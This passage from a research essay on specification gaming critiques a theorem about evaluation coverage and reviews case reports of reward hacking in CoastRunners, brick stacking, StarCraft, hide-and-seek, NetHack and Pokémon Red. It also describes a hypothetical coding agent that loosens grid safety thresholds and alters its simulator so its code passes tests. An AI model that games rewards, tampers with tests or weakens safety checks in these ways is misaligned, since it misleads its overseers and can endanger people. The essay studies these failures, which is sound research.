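The fall in coverage depends on α staying constant. Wang and Huang defend their axiom by ruling out α = 0, since giving an agent several tools that never interact would serve little purpose. But each tool could also interact with a fixed number of others, however many tools there are. If each interacts with exactly two others, T tools have 2T qualities, and two checks per tool cover them all for any T.

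Coverage also counts every quality equally, although the new interactions may matter little. Suppose that, in the 100-tool case, correct use of each tool is worth 1 and each interaction is worth 0.01. A designer who checks the most valuable qualities first still covers 92 per cent of the total value by checking only 18 per cent of the qualities. Coverage by value falls to about half at 1,000 tools, so the problem returns, but only in a much larger world than the simple count suggests.

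A more basic difficulty is that Wang and Huang measure coverage by the number of scores, when it should depend on which qualities affect the score. An obvious reply to the theorem is that a single evaluator could judge all of an agent's work and account for every interaction without listing each one. Wang and Huang answer that this evaluator still produces only one number, so K is 1 and coverage is close to zero. But a single score equal to the true objective would cause no distortion, however many qualities it combined. In their equations, if rᵢ equals wᵢ for every quality, the agent's weights are exactly the designer's.

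The economic literature supports this reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the ideal result is attainable if employer and worker share an objective. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk, not by the number of signals they contain. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) discuss the standard remedy of selling the firm to the worker, who then keeps the profits, and compare it to giving a robot the true human utility function. Profit is a single number, but it gives the owner a reason to attend to anything that affects it.

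Nobody knows how to write that function for an open environment, and a designer can't include an interaction that hasn't occurred to anyone, so the reply doesn't show that ordinary evaluations are safe from gaming. It does show that having fewer outputs than the work has qualities doesn't by itself make gaming inevitable. Omitted qualities may also improve along with evaluated ones, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that this can reduce the distortion, but point out that some remains if the connection is imperfect.

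The final step of Proposition 2 has a gap. Wang and Huang conclude that, with enough tools, distortion exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage, and they cite Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls. But Proposition 1 only compares the agent with the ideal at one level of coverage. The next calculation shows that distortion can fall along with coverage. It extends the earlier square-root example to many equally valuable qualities, with each check still rewarding its quality at its true worth.

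| Coverage | Value lost when λ = 0.5 | Value lost when λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 5.7% | 41% |
| 18% | 4.9% | 56% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 79% |

With λ at 0.5, the agent has learned enough of the true objective to divide its effort sensibly when the reward doesn't interfere, and at 2 per cent coverage the reward interferes with very little. With λ at 0.99, the reward dominates, and the loss keeps rising until coverage falls to about 1 per cent. The loss would also rise when λ is 0.5 if the designer concentrated the same total reward on fewer checks.

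An agent that learns to play a game from scratch has no other source of the designer's objective, which corresponds to λ = 1. This value is just outside the range the theorem covers, but in the square-root example it makes the loss rise at every step as coverage falls. The conclusion of Proposition 2 may therefore be right for such agents, though the published proof doesn't establish it.

Even a complete proof would describe only one form of gaming, the neglect of unmeasured qualities. The earlier result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that omitted attributes end at their minimum, is also about neglect. The agent in the model already knows what each kind of effort will earn, so it has nothing to discover. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to statewide tests. Leaking answers is an exploit that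 someone has to think of first, unlike drilling students for a test at the expense of creativity, which is neglect. Wang and Huang do consider agents that undermine their own evaluation, but only as conjecture.

They also propose a test, left to future work, that would give the same model progressively larger sets of tools and measure the qualities its evaluation omits. Nadaf (2026) turns their idea of distortion into a score for how poorly a set of checks covers each quality, in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. Nadaf's experiments compare two reward models on pairs of answers and don't vary the number of tools, so they don't test Proposition 2.

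### Loopholes that nobody finds

A larger world may contain more loopholes but also make them harder to find. This is a serious objection to predicting more gaming from a count of loopholes.

Suppose an agent has four actions available at every step and tries sequences at random. A small world has one loophole, which requires a particular sequence of ten actions, out of 4^10, or about a million. A larger world has ten loopholes, but each requires a particular sequence of twelve actions, out of about 17 million. The table gives the average number of loopholes the agent finds.

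| Random attempts | Small world (1 loophole) | Large world (10 loopholes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 10 million | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 100 million | 1.00 | 10.0 |

With a million attempts or fewer, the agent finds slightly more loopholes in the small world, even though the large world contains ten times as many. With ten million attempts, it finds several times as many in the large world. The balance between the two effects therefore depends on search power, and a researcher who tested only weak agents could easily conclude that larger worlds were safer.

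Prior knowledge can help an agent find loopholes far more than extra attempts can. If an agent knows enough to rule out two of the four actions at each step, it has just 4,096 twelve-step sequences to consider, and it will probably find some of the loopholes within a few thousand attempts. Feedback along the way helps even more. If each correct action earned a small reward, an agent could work out a ten-step sequence one action at a time, in no more than 40 trials. The boat that circled for points had this kind of feedback, since it earned points as soon as it hit each target.

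Amodei and colleagues recognised that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted. A highly capable agent working on the same grid, with the same flawed reward for fewer outages, might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code kept passing the tests. The NetHack loophole that only a stronger agent uncovered suggests that weaker agents can also miss flaws in real games.

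This objection is weakened by the fact that a larger world also makes intended solutions harder to find. An agent learns whatever earns reward soonest and most reliably. If the intended route takes thousands of steps and a loophole takes twelve, the loophole has an advantage even if it is also hard to find. The agent also needs only one loophole, and when loopholes vary in difficulty, the easiest of many is likely to be easier than the easiest of a few. The table omits this effect because it gives all ten loopholes the same length. Calculation can't settle how these effects balance in practice, but tests that lengthen the chain of tasks for a fixed agent can help.

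### What designers leave unwritten

Designers may foresee a smaller share of loopholes as the world grows, whether or not agents find them. Suppose a designer checks all 45 pairs of mechanisms in the smaller environment, then puts ten times as much work into the one with a hundred mechanisms. The designer can then check 450 of the 4,950 pairs, or 9 per cent. Wang and Huang reason in much the same way, and the argument is more convincing about foresight than about the severity of gaming. It requires only that interactions multiply faster than the time available to think about them.

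Longer episodes make it hopeless to check every sequence of actions. With four actions available at each step, someone reviewing one sequence per second without a break would need 12 days to check all the ten-step sequences and about 35,000 years to check all the twenty-step sequences.

A designer can cover an enormous number of trajectories with one good rule. The rule for deciding who has won a game of Go, for example, applies to every possible game. The number of trajectories matters when different trajectories raise different concerns and the rule covers only some of them. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water on the way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues classify this as a negative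 side effect, separate from reward hacking, and expect such effects to proliferate in complex environments. Under the broader definition of specification gaming, breaking the vase to save time can also count as exploiting a loophole.

Lawyers and economists have long faced a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation, and real contracts almost never do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It omits exceptions the parties probably intend, such as excusing delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

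Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for many of the same reasons that contracts are. Designers can't think of everything, and working out what should happen in each case takes time and money. Some things that matter can't be verified or, in AI, turned into a reward with known techniques. Designers may also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to revise the reward once they know more. They conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

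The share of omissions can grow in a larger world even if designers behave sensibly, because each clause takes effort to write. Suppose a mishap causes 100 units of harm, and writing a clause to prevent it takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If there are ten possible mishaps, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening, every clause prevents 10 units of expected harm and is worth writing. In a larger world with a thousand possible mishaps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, every clause prevents only 0.1 units, so a designer who considers them one at a time writes none. The total expected harm without any clauses is 100 units in both worlds.

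That calculation is too optimistic for a learning agent. Leaving hurricanes out of a contract doesn't make them more likely to strike. But if one of the thousand rare events earns extra reward, training can make the agent bring it about in every episode, even if it had only a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring under ordinary behaviour.

People usually manage with incomplete contracts because they rely on much that the contract leaves out. Suppose the mover in the vase example were a person, paid by the box under a contract with no term about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that she would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for breaking it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A designer who is used to dealing with people may not notice how many implied terms an instruction contains, such as that "get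 coffee" also means getting it without hurting anyone in the break room.

Closed tasks need few implied terms. In noughts and crosses there is nothing to break, and the written rules cover everything a player can do. In an open environment, each new kind of object brings expectations about how to treat it, and these may change with the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot moving boxes might be right to break a vase in its way if the boxes contained medical equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase were sacred to those patients. A general rule against disturbing the surroundings would get some of these cases wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a complete list of human norms as impossible to write as a complete contract, so they argue that agents will need a way to consult human norms and institutions.

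Later work applies the same reasoning to language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that real applications are too complex for anyone to generate every possibility and assign it a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that agents that use tools have far more possible interactions than fixed tests and rule-based evaluators can cover. Neither paper quantifies how the uncovered share changes as the environment grows.

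Unlike the box-moving robot, language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about vases, coffee and other people's property, so they may supply some implied terms themselves. This could slow the growth in harmful omissions, because the designer would no longer have to write down every expectation. But an agent can know a norm and still not follow it. If walking around the vase takes longer and the reward depends only on speed, further training will favour breaking the vase.

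## Case reports from small and closed tasks

Researchers have found loopholes even in tasks small enough for a designer to check, where they should be rare if omissions multiply as a world grows. The reported cases involve a boat race, a pair of toy bricks, a robot hand and skirmishes between a few soldiers. They date from 2002 to 2021, and each system learned one task from scratch, without the general knowledge of today's language models. The cases are still useful because the tasks are simple enough to show what each designer missed.

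### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect that aim, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

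The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The length of an episode affects this loophole. Suppose finishing the race takes 30 steps and earns 15 points in total, after which the boat earns nothing, while circling in the lagoon earns 0.3 points a step until the episode ends.

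| Episode length | Finish the race | Circle in the lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 15 | 12 |
| 50 steps | 15 | 15 |
| 100 steps | 15 | 30 |
| 1,000 steps | 15 | 300 |

Circling earns more points than finishing the race once an episode exceeds 50 steps. The course, the boat and the targets are the same in every row, so longer episodes alone can create a loophole. If the boat's controller were given the episode's end time, it could score even higher by circling first and finishing at the last moment. This strategy would hardly be racing, but it would earn 36 points in 100 steps.

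The designer could end every episode at 50 steps, but this works only if the course is short enough. If finishing took 60 steps and earned 15 points, the boat could earn 18 points in the same 60 steps by circling in the lagoon. Any time limit long enough for the boat to finish would also let it score more by circling.

Discounting has a similar effect to a time limit. In an endless episode, circling is worth 0.3/(1 − γ), which is 3 points at γ = 0.9 and 30 points at γ = 0.99. If the 15 points for racing arrive evenly over the 30 steps, racing is worth about 4.8 points at γ = 0.9 and 13 at γ = 0.99. The best policy is racing at the lower γ and circling at the higher one. A researcher who raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted would create the loophole without changing the environment.

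Someone who knew how quickly the targets reappeared could have found the real loophole by comparing the points available per minute in the lagoon and on the course. But using a game's own score as the reward was standard practice, so there was little to prompt the comparison. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the game's designers had laid out the targets slightly differently or left out the lagoon.

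OpenAI proposed three kinds of fixes but didn't report trying any of them on the game. The agent could imitate human players, learn from human ratings of its episodes, or train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei warned that the last approach could also go wrong, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much.

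Krakovna and colleagues attribute the circling to a badly designed shaping reward. But according to OpenAI, the score was the entire reward, so potential-based shaping would have helped only if the designers had also added a reward for finishing.

### The brick and the camera

Designers can also make mistakes when they write a reward specifically for the task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, so the researchers added smaller rewards for earlier stages. In the published version, the arm could earn 0.125 at each step for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table, and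 1 for having stacked it.

The designers of these rewards calculated the one for grasping from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm learned to raise that face by turning the brick over, which was much easier than stacking it.

A designer could have found this loophole by working out the reward for a brick resting on each of its sides. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these criteria. Popov and colleagues eventually obtained a policy that stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

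They also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards by starting training episodes at various points along an already trained controller's successful attempts. The arm then often started close to a finished stack, so the reward for stacking was enough by itself and there was no grasping reward to get wrong. This solution requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

Another of their failures may have been a learning problem rather than gaming. The arm sometimes held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Under the published rewards, holding the brick could earn at most 0.5 a step, even with the bonus for bringing it close to the other brick, or 75 an episode. Popov and colleagues treat an average above 100 as a sign that a policy stacks reliably. Unless the earlier rewards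 were very different, the arm was stuck with a mediocre policy because it hadn't discovered a better one, and a stronger agent might have stacked the bricks without any change to the reward.

People can usually recognise a finished stack without writing a formula for it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to train agents, including a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that a person repeatedly watched two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward from these choices. The evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

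The loophole arose because a single camera image loses depth, so a hand some way in front of the object can look much the same as a hand close to it. The designers had no reward formula to check, but they could have asked which different scenes would look alike to the evaluators. They fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Although the simulated world contained little besides the hand and the object, the specification also depended on human eyesight, which was not part of the simulation.

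### Regenerating shields

The StarCraft cases involve more mechanisms, although the tasks are still small. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) strips StarCraft II of almost everything except the fighting. In each of 14 scenarios, a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. The agents don't gather resources or construct buildings, and a battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat. The battles are also quite predictable. *SMACv2* (2022), which revises the benchmark, reports that in many scenarios a policy responding only to the time elapsed could win some of the battles.

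By default, the team of agents gets 1 point for each point of health or shield it removes from enemies, 10 for each kill and 200 for victory. The total is then scaled so that the maximum should be 20, according to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a reimplementation that runs without StarCraft II. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that regenerate when nobody is attacking them. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to repeatedly let the enemies' shields recover and then attack again, when they could have killed them.

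For example, if five enemies each have 100 points of health and 50 points of shield, defeating them without any regeneration earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory, or 1,000 before scaling. If the agents instead kill four, remove the fifth's shield and leave it alive until time runs out, they give up 100 points for its health, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory. But each time the shield fully recovers, they can earn another 50 points by removing it, so seven more removals earn them more than they gave up.

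This loophole also depends on time. *JaxMARL* (2023), which contains another reimplementation of the battles, omits shields and gives the Protoss extra health instead. It explains that shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat, so they are unlikely to recharge during a single skirmish. That is reasonable for a short fight, but one scenario pits three Stalkers, which can shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. Samvelyan and colleagues note that the Stalkers have to keep retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps. At half a second a step, the rate Michalski and colleagues use, that is 50 seconds, long enough for shields to recharge.

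*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) documents the exploit in that scenario. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every battle. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Most case reports describe only the behaviour the researchers eventually noticed, but this one shows agents learning the intended solution and then abandoning it for a loophole. The environment stayed the same throughout, so the change supports the claim that more search uncovers more loopholes, at least for this algorithm and scenario.

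Readers of the original paper could easily have spotted the problem, since it describes both the reward for damage and the regenerating shields. Samvelyan and colleagues also provide a simpler reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, under which farming shields earns nothing, but they recommend the default reward so that researchers can compare results fairly. Dharna and colleagues write that the exploit was patched, but agents could evidently still farm shields in 2021.

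### Closed on paper, open in implementation

Agents rewarded only for the result, without reward shaping, still gamed the battles. They ran out of the area where they controlled their units and let the built-in AI fight for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. A falling win rate can reveal shield farming, but it would not have revealed this exploit, because the victories were genuine. The researchers wanted the agents to win by their own fighting, and neither the reward nor the win rate measured that.

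Someone who read only the rules of the skirmish would have had no reason to expect this loophole, because they describe two small armies, a map and a short list of actions. But the battles ran inside the full commercial game. Michalski and colleagues note that the game is a download of about 3.7 gigabytes and that the benchmark uses only some of its features. The game's source code is secret, so the designers could not read it to find out what would happen to units that left the area. They could have discovered the problem by sending a unit over the boundary, if they had thought to try.

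The released benchmark removes another built-in aid to the agents. StarCraft II units normally fight back automatically when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that don't, so that the agents would have to work out their own tactics.

An older case shows that even a circuit with a single purpose can draw on its surroundings. In an experiment published in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. They ran candidate designs on real hardware, a board of programmable switches connecting components such as transistors. According to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which an oscillator usually needs to keep time. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles a second, and a steady rhythm.

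One circuit achieved a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver. It used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial, picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Each test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the amplified signal was often stable for that long.

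The scoring rule was part of the problem, since it rewarded noise and tested stability too briefly. Checking the rule could have revealed both weaknesses, and a longer test would probably have rejected the circuit. But a diagram of the board would not have shown the computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Dharna and colleagues don't report a fix. Shielding the board from radio waves would have closed this particular loophole, but Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution on real hardware might exploit any physical property that affects the circuit.

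Both tasks were designed as closed, but their implementations left them open, which makes the 2016 claim harder to test. Its defenders can reasonably count the StarCraft engine and the laboratory as part of the environment's complexity. But every program runs on a computer in some physical setting, so almost any loophole in a small task could be explained afterwards by pointing to something outside it. To avoid this, researchers would have to rate a task's openness before they look for loopholes. The loopholes in the boat race, brick and shield cases arose from the ordinary mechanics of each task, so they can be explained without pointing to anything outside it. These cases show that gaming can occur in environments that aren't very complex.

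### How researchers collected the cases

Case reports can't show how common gaming is, because people collect them for being surprising. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Dharna and colleagues got 16 of their 26 accounts directly from the scientists involved and invited readers to send more. Neither collection includes a count of the tasks in which agents did what their designers wanted.

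Without that count, a list can even mislead readers about which tasks are gamed more often. Suppose researchers build 1,000 small tasks and 50 large ones, and notice gaming in 2 per cent of the small tasks and 20 per cent of the large ones. If they report every case, the list will contain 20 small tasks and 10 large ones. A reader might conclude that gaming is more common in small tasks, when it is ten times as common in large ones. The opposite mistake is also possible if researchers fix loopholes in small tasks without reporting them and write papers only about the more spectacular ones.

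Retelling introduces further errors. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's agent played a web game. That error is minor, but their account of StarCraft is inconsistent about the order of events. In one place, the agents leave the battlefield after the researchers have patched the shield exploit, and in another they do so in the first experiments. The order matters because the case shows agents finding a new loophole after a repair only if the patch came first. Otherwise, the two exploits may be unrelated.

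Judgements about what inspection could have revealed are also unreliable because they are made in hindsight. It is easy to see that a brick has an underside or that a shield grows back once someone has described the exploit. A fairer test would ask designers to list a specification's loopholes before training, then compare their lists with what the agents found. None of these reports includes such a list, so they can't show what share of the loopholes the designers would have foreseen.

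## Case reports from open game worlds

Reports from larger game worlds describe loopholes that depend on several mechanisms at once, each of which works properly by itself, whereas the mistake in the brick-stacking reward could be found by considering only the brick. Detailed accounts exist for a simulated hide-and-seek playground, the dungeon game NetHack, the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Red, and Minecraft.

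### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a team of hiders and a team of seekers trained against each other in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 96 of each episode's 240 steps while the hiders prepared. At each later step, the hiders gained 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite.

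This reward captures the point of the game well, so most of the trouble came from the simulated world. In early versions, some hiders ran off behind a wall. They could do this because they had a head start, they could run while holding a wall, and the floor had no edges. Children playing in a field know without being told that they have to stay nearby. The researchers walled in the area and penalised agents 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

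The teams then responded to each other's strategies. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the forts and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box and riding it across the arena to the fort, a strategy the researchers called box surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box first.

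In the simulator, the movement action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground, and grabbing a box attached it to the agent. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab it and propel itself sideways, taking the box with it. A real person can't slide a box they are standing on by pulling it, because their feet push back on the box as hard as their hands pull.

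The fault in the physics appears only when an agent grabs the box it is standing on, so a designer who tested movement on the floor, grabbing from beside a box, and climbing a ramp would have found nothing wrong. Seekers also had little reason to try this until the hiders had learned to lock the ramps far from their forts. To foresee box surfing, the designers would have needed to predict the hiders' strategy as well as notice the fault.

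The hiders also exploited the physics. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that when hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the simulator's handling of contact let it pass through the wall and out of the arena. The seekers could no longer reach it. The researchers had added the walls to stop the hiders from running away. Leaving them out would not have helped, since the hiders could then have carried the ramps off.

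The timing of box surfing shows how much the list of known loopholes depends on when researchers stop training. With the default settings, agents reached the ramp-locking stage in 34 hours. At the same rate, 380 million episodes would take about four days. A team that stopped after a day and a half could have sincerely reported that its agents used boxes and ramps as intended.

Baker and colleagues ran a side experiment that comes closer than the anecdotes to testing whether more complex worlds produce more exploits. They simplified the arena in several ways without changing the amount of data in each training update. All three versions with random walls produced the full sequence of six strategies, including box surfing. Of the four versions without walls, one produced four strategies and the others produced two. Box surfing therefore appeared only in the more complex arenas.

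This result fits the 2016 claim, but the experiment counted all strategies, whether or not they exploited a fault. Forts are harder to build without walls, so the later strategies may have had no purpose in the simpler arenas. In two of the simplest versions, the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields, much as they had in the original endless playground.

In another variant, the seekers earned points for collecting food, and the hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. However, the rules for the preparation period kept the seekers from moving themselves but did not stop the hiders from pushing them, so the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes.

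Baker and colleagues trained hiders with and without a penalty for going near the outer walls. The penalty delayed the trapping strategy but didn't stop it. With no penalty, the strategy took about 35 billion samples of experience to emerge. When the penalty applied only after the preparation period, it took 70 billion. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and learned to push the seekers away with a long box, which took 140 billion. Baker and colleagues called the behaviour surprising and effective and didn't describe it as a flaw, so it may not count as gaming, though a designer who wanted the seekers to have a fair chance would probably say it does.

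### Camping in NetHack

In the NetHack cases, one loophole is visible in the scoring rule, and another would have been much harder to foresee. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with 631 submissions. The organisers ranked agents by games won, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent won a game, so the median score decided the order.

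According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" in the early levels of the dungeon, killing monsters for points instead of progressing towards the amulet that a player needs to win. The account by Hambro and colleagues suggests that at least some of this gaming was a deliberate choice by the entrants. They wrote the top three agents by hand as ordinary programs, and the best neural-network agent also relied heavily on handwritten rules. Hambro and colleagues also describe the "intentional restriction" of agents to the upper levels, and agents that cut games short once they passed a certain score, to save evaluation time.

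Ranking by median encourages caution. Suppose a cautious agent scores 4,000 in every game, while a bolder one scores 30,000 in four games out of ten and 1,000 in the rest. The bolder agent averages 12,600, but its median is only 1,000, so it ranks below the cautious one. The competition also made agents play every type of character, and weak ones such as the Tourist were safer near the surface, away from dangerous monsters. But agents that camped there instead of exploring often ran out of food and starved.

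In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained only on the score rushed down the dungeon for the points and gold on new levels before it was strong enough to survive there. The score by itself therefore doesn't always lead to camping, and the median ranking may be a better explanation for it.

The organisers could predict camping without knowing about cursed items or krakens because they knew that a high score and a win were different things. They accepted the score because it generally corresponds to good play, but that correspondence is weak at the level the agents had reached. The winning agent's median score was 5,300, whereas human players who win the game average nearly 7 million.

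A NetHack player starts with a pet that helps to kill monsters. Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent trained on the game's score killed its pet 99.4 per cent of the time. Killing the pet earned points and left more monsters for the agent to kill for points later. Someone reading the scoring rule might notice that killing a pet earns points, but to predict this behaviour they would also have to realise that a helpful pet takes points away from its owner.

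### The false Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues wanted to give agents some common sense about NetHack. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of short in-game messages, such as "The door opens", and had it choose the better one. They turned its choices into a numerical reward and added this to the task reward. In the Oracle task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down.

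Their agent appeared to succeed in about 30 per cent of games, although Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 per cent. Earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the hero hallucinate. A hallucinating hero sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the monster looked like the Oracle at some point before the hallucination wore off, the agent received the reward.

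The task's success check relied on the symbols displayed around the hero, and hallucination changes those symbols. An experienced player would know what hallucination does, and the programmer would know what the check read, but foreseeing the loophole required connecting the two facts. The agent also had to wait without killing the monster, because NetHack has hundreds of different monsters and the creature might change its appearance hundreds of times before it looked like the Oracle.

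Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't find this loophole. An agent that dies early is unlikely to meet a yellow mold, recognise the benefit of eating it and survive the next encounter. The language model's preferences favoured exploration, fighting and survival, and an agent trained only on those preferences generally played sensibly. The gaming emerged when the researchers combined the two rewards, so they named it "misalignment by composition". Training on the preference-based reward helped the agent survive long enough to find the loophole, and the task reward then reinforced its use.

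This supports the claim that a more capable agent finds more loopholes in the same environment, but greater capability didn't make gaming inevitable. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping the meaning almost the same, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The game, the faulty check and the learning algorithm hadn't changed, so a single training run could easily have made the task seem sound.

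Once the researchers knew the cause, they added the condition that the hero must not be hallucinating. The agent still solved the task, but less often. The new condition covers only the effect they had discovered, while a check of the character's true identity would also cover any other effect that disguised a monster on the screen.

### Water and flowers in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, the player explores towns and countryside, catches creatures and defeats a series of rivals. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the game's large range of possible policies to its 151 species, many combinations of moves, and numerous items. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge for defeating a major opponent, so a developer named Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar places.

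Whidden explains, in an account reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, that the program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at each step. If no stored image was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen. This worked well at first, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where changing combinations of animated water, flowers and people walking around kept producing images that counted as new.

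A few moving parts can make a game screen look new thousands of times. If three characters can each stand on any of 20 squares and the water has eight frames of animation, they can produce up to 64,000 different screens without the agent taking a step. A program that treated every difference as new would reward the agent far more for standing there than for walking through several towns.

Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. Suppose the animations change at most 8 per cent of the picture, while a new location changes at least 30 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent would let the agent earn rewards by watching the water, but any threshold between 8 and 30 per cent would force it to travel. If bad weather changed half the screen, however, or two distant caves looked nearly identical, no threshold would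 separate new places from old ones.

Klissarov and colleagues dealt with repetition differently in NetHack. They divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance was worth an eighth as much as the first. Even an endless series of identical messages would earn only about 1.2 times the reward for the first. Without this adjustment, the agent fell into endless loops of trying to use armour and weapons that its available actions didn't let it handle. Counting repetitions works for messages because the words are identical each time. It would have done little about the Pokémon animations if the program had treated each slightly different screen as new.

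Researchers already knew about this kind of trap from a thought experiment called the noisy TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things finds a television showing random images and never leaves. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the difficulty to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, which included an early remedy that rewards the agent for improving its predictions. The agent can't get better at predicting random images, so they soon stop earning a reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, to measure how the distraction affected learning.

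The harm to performance varies. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that earns a bonus for novelty with one that explores by a different method. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long as the other in the room with the television, but adding the television reduced its success rate by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

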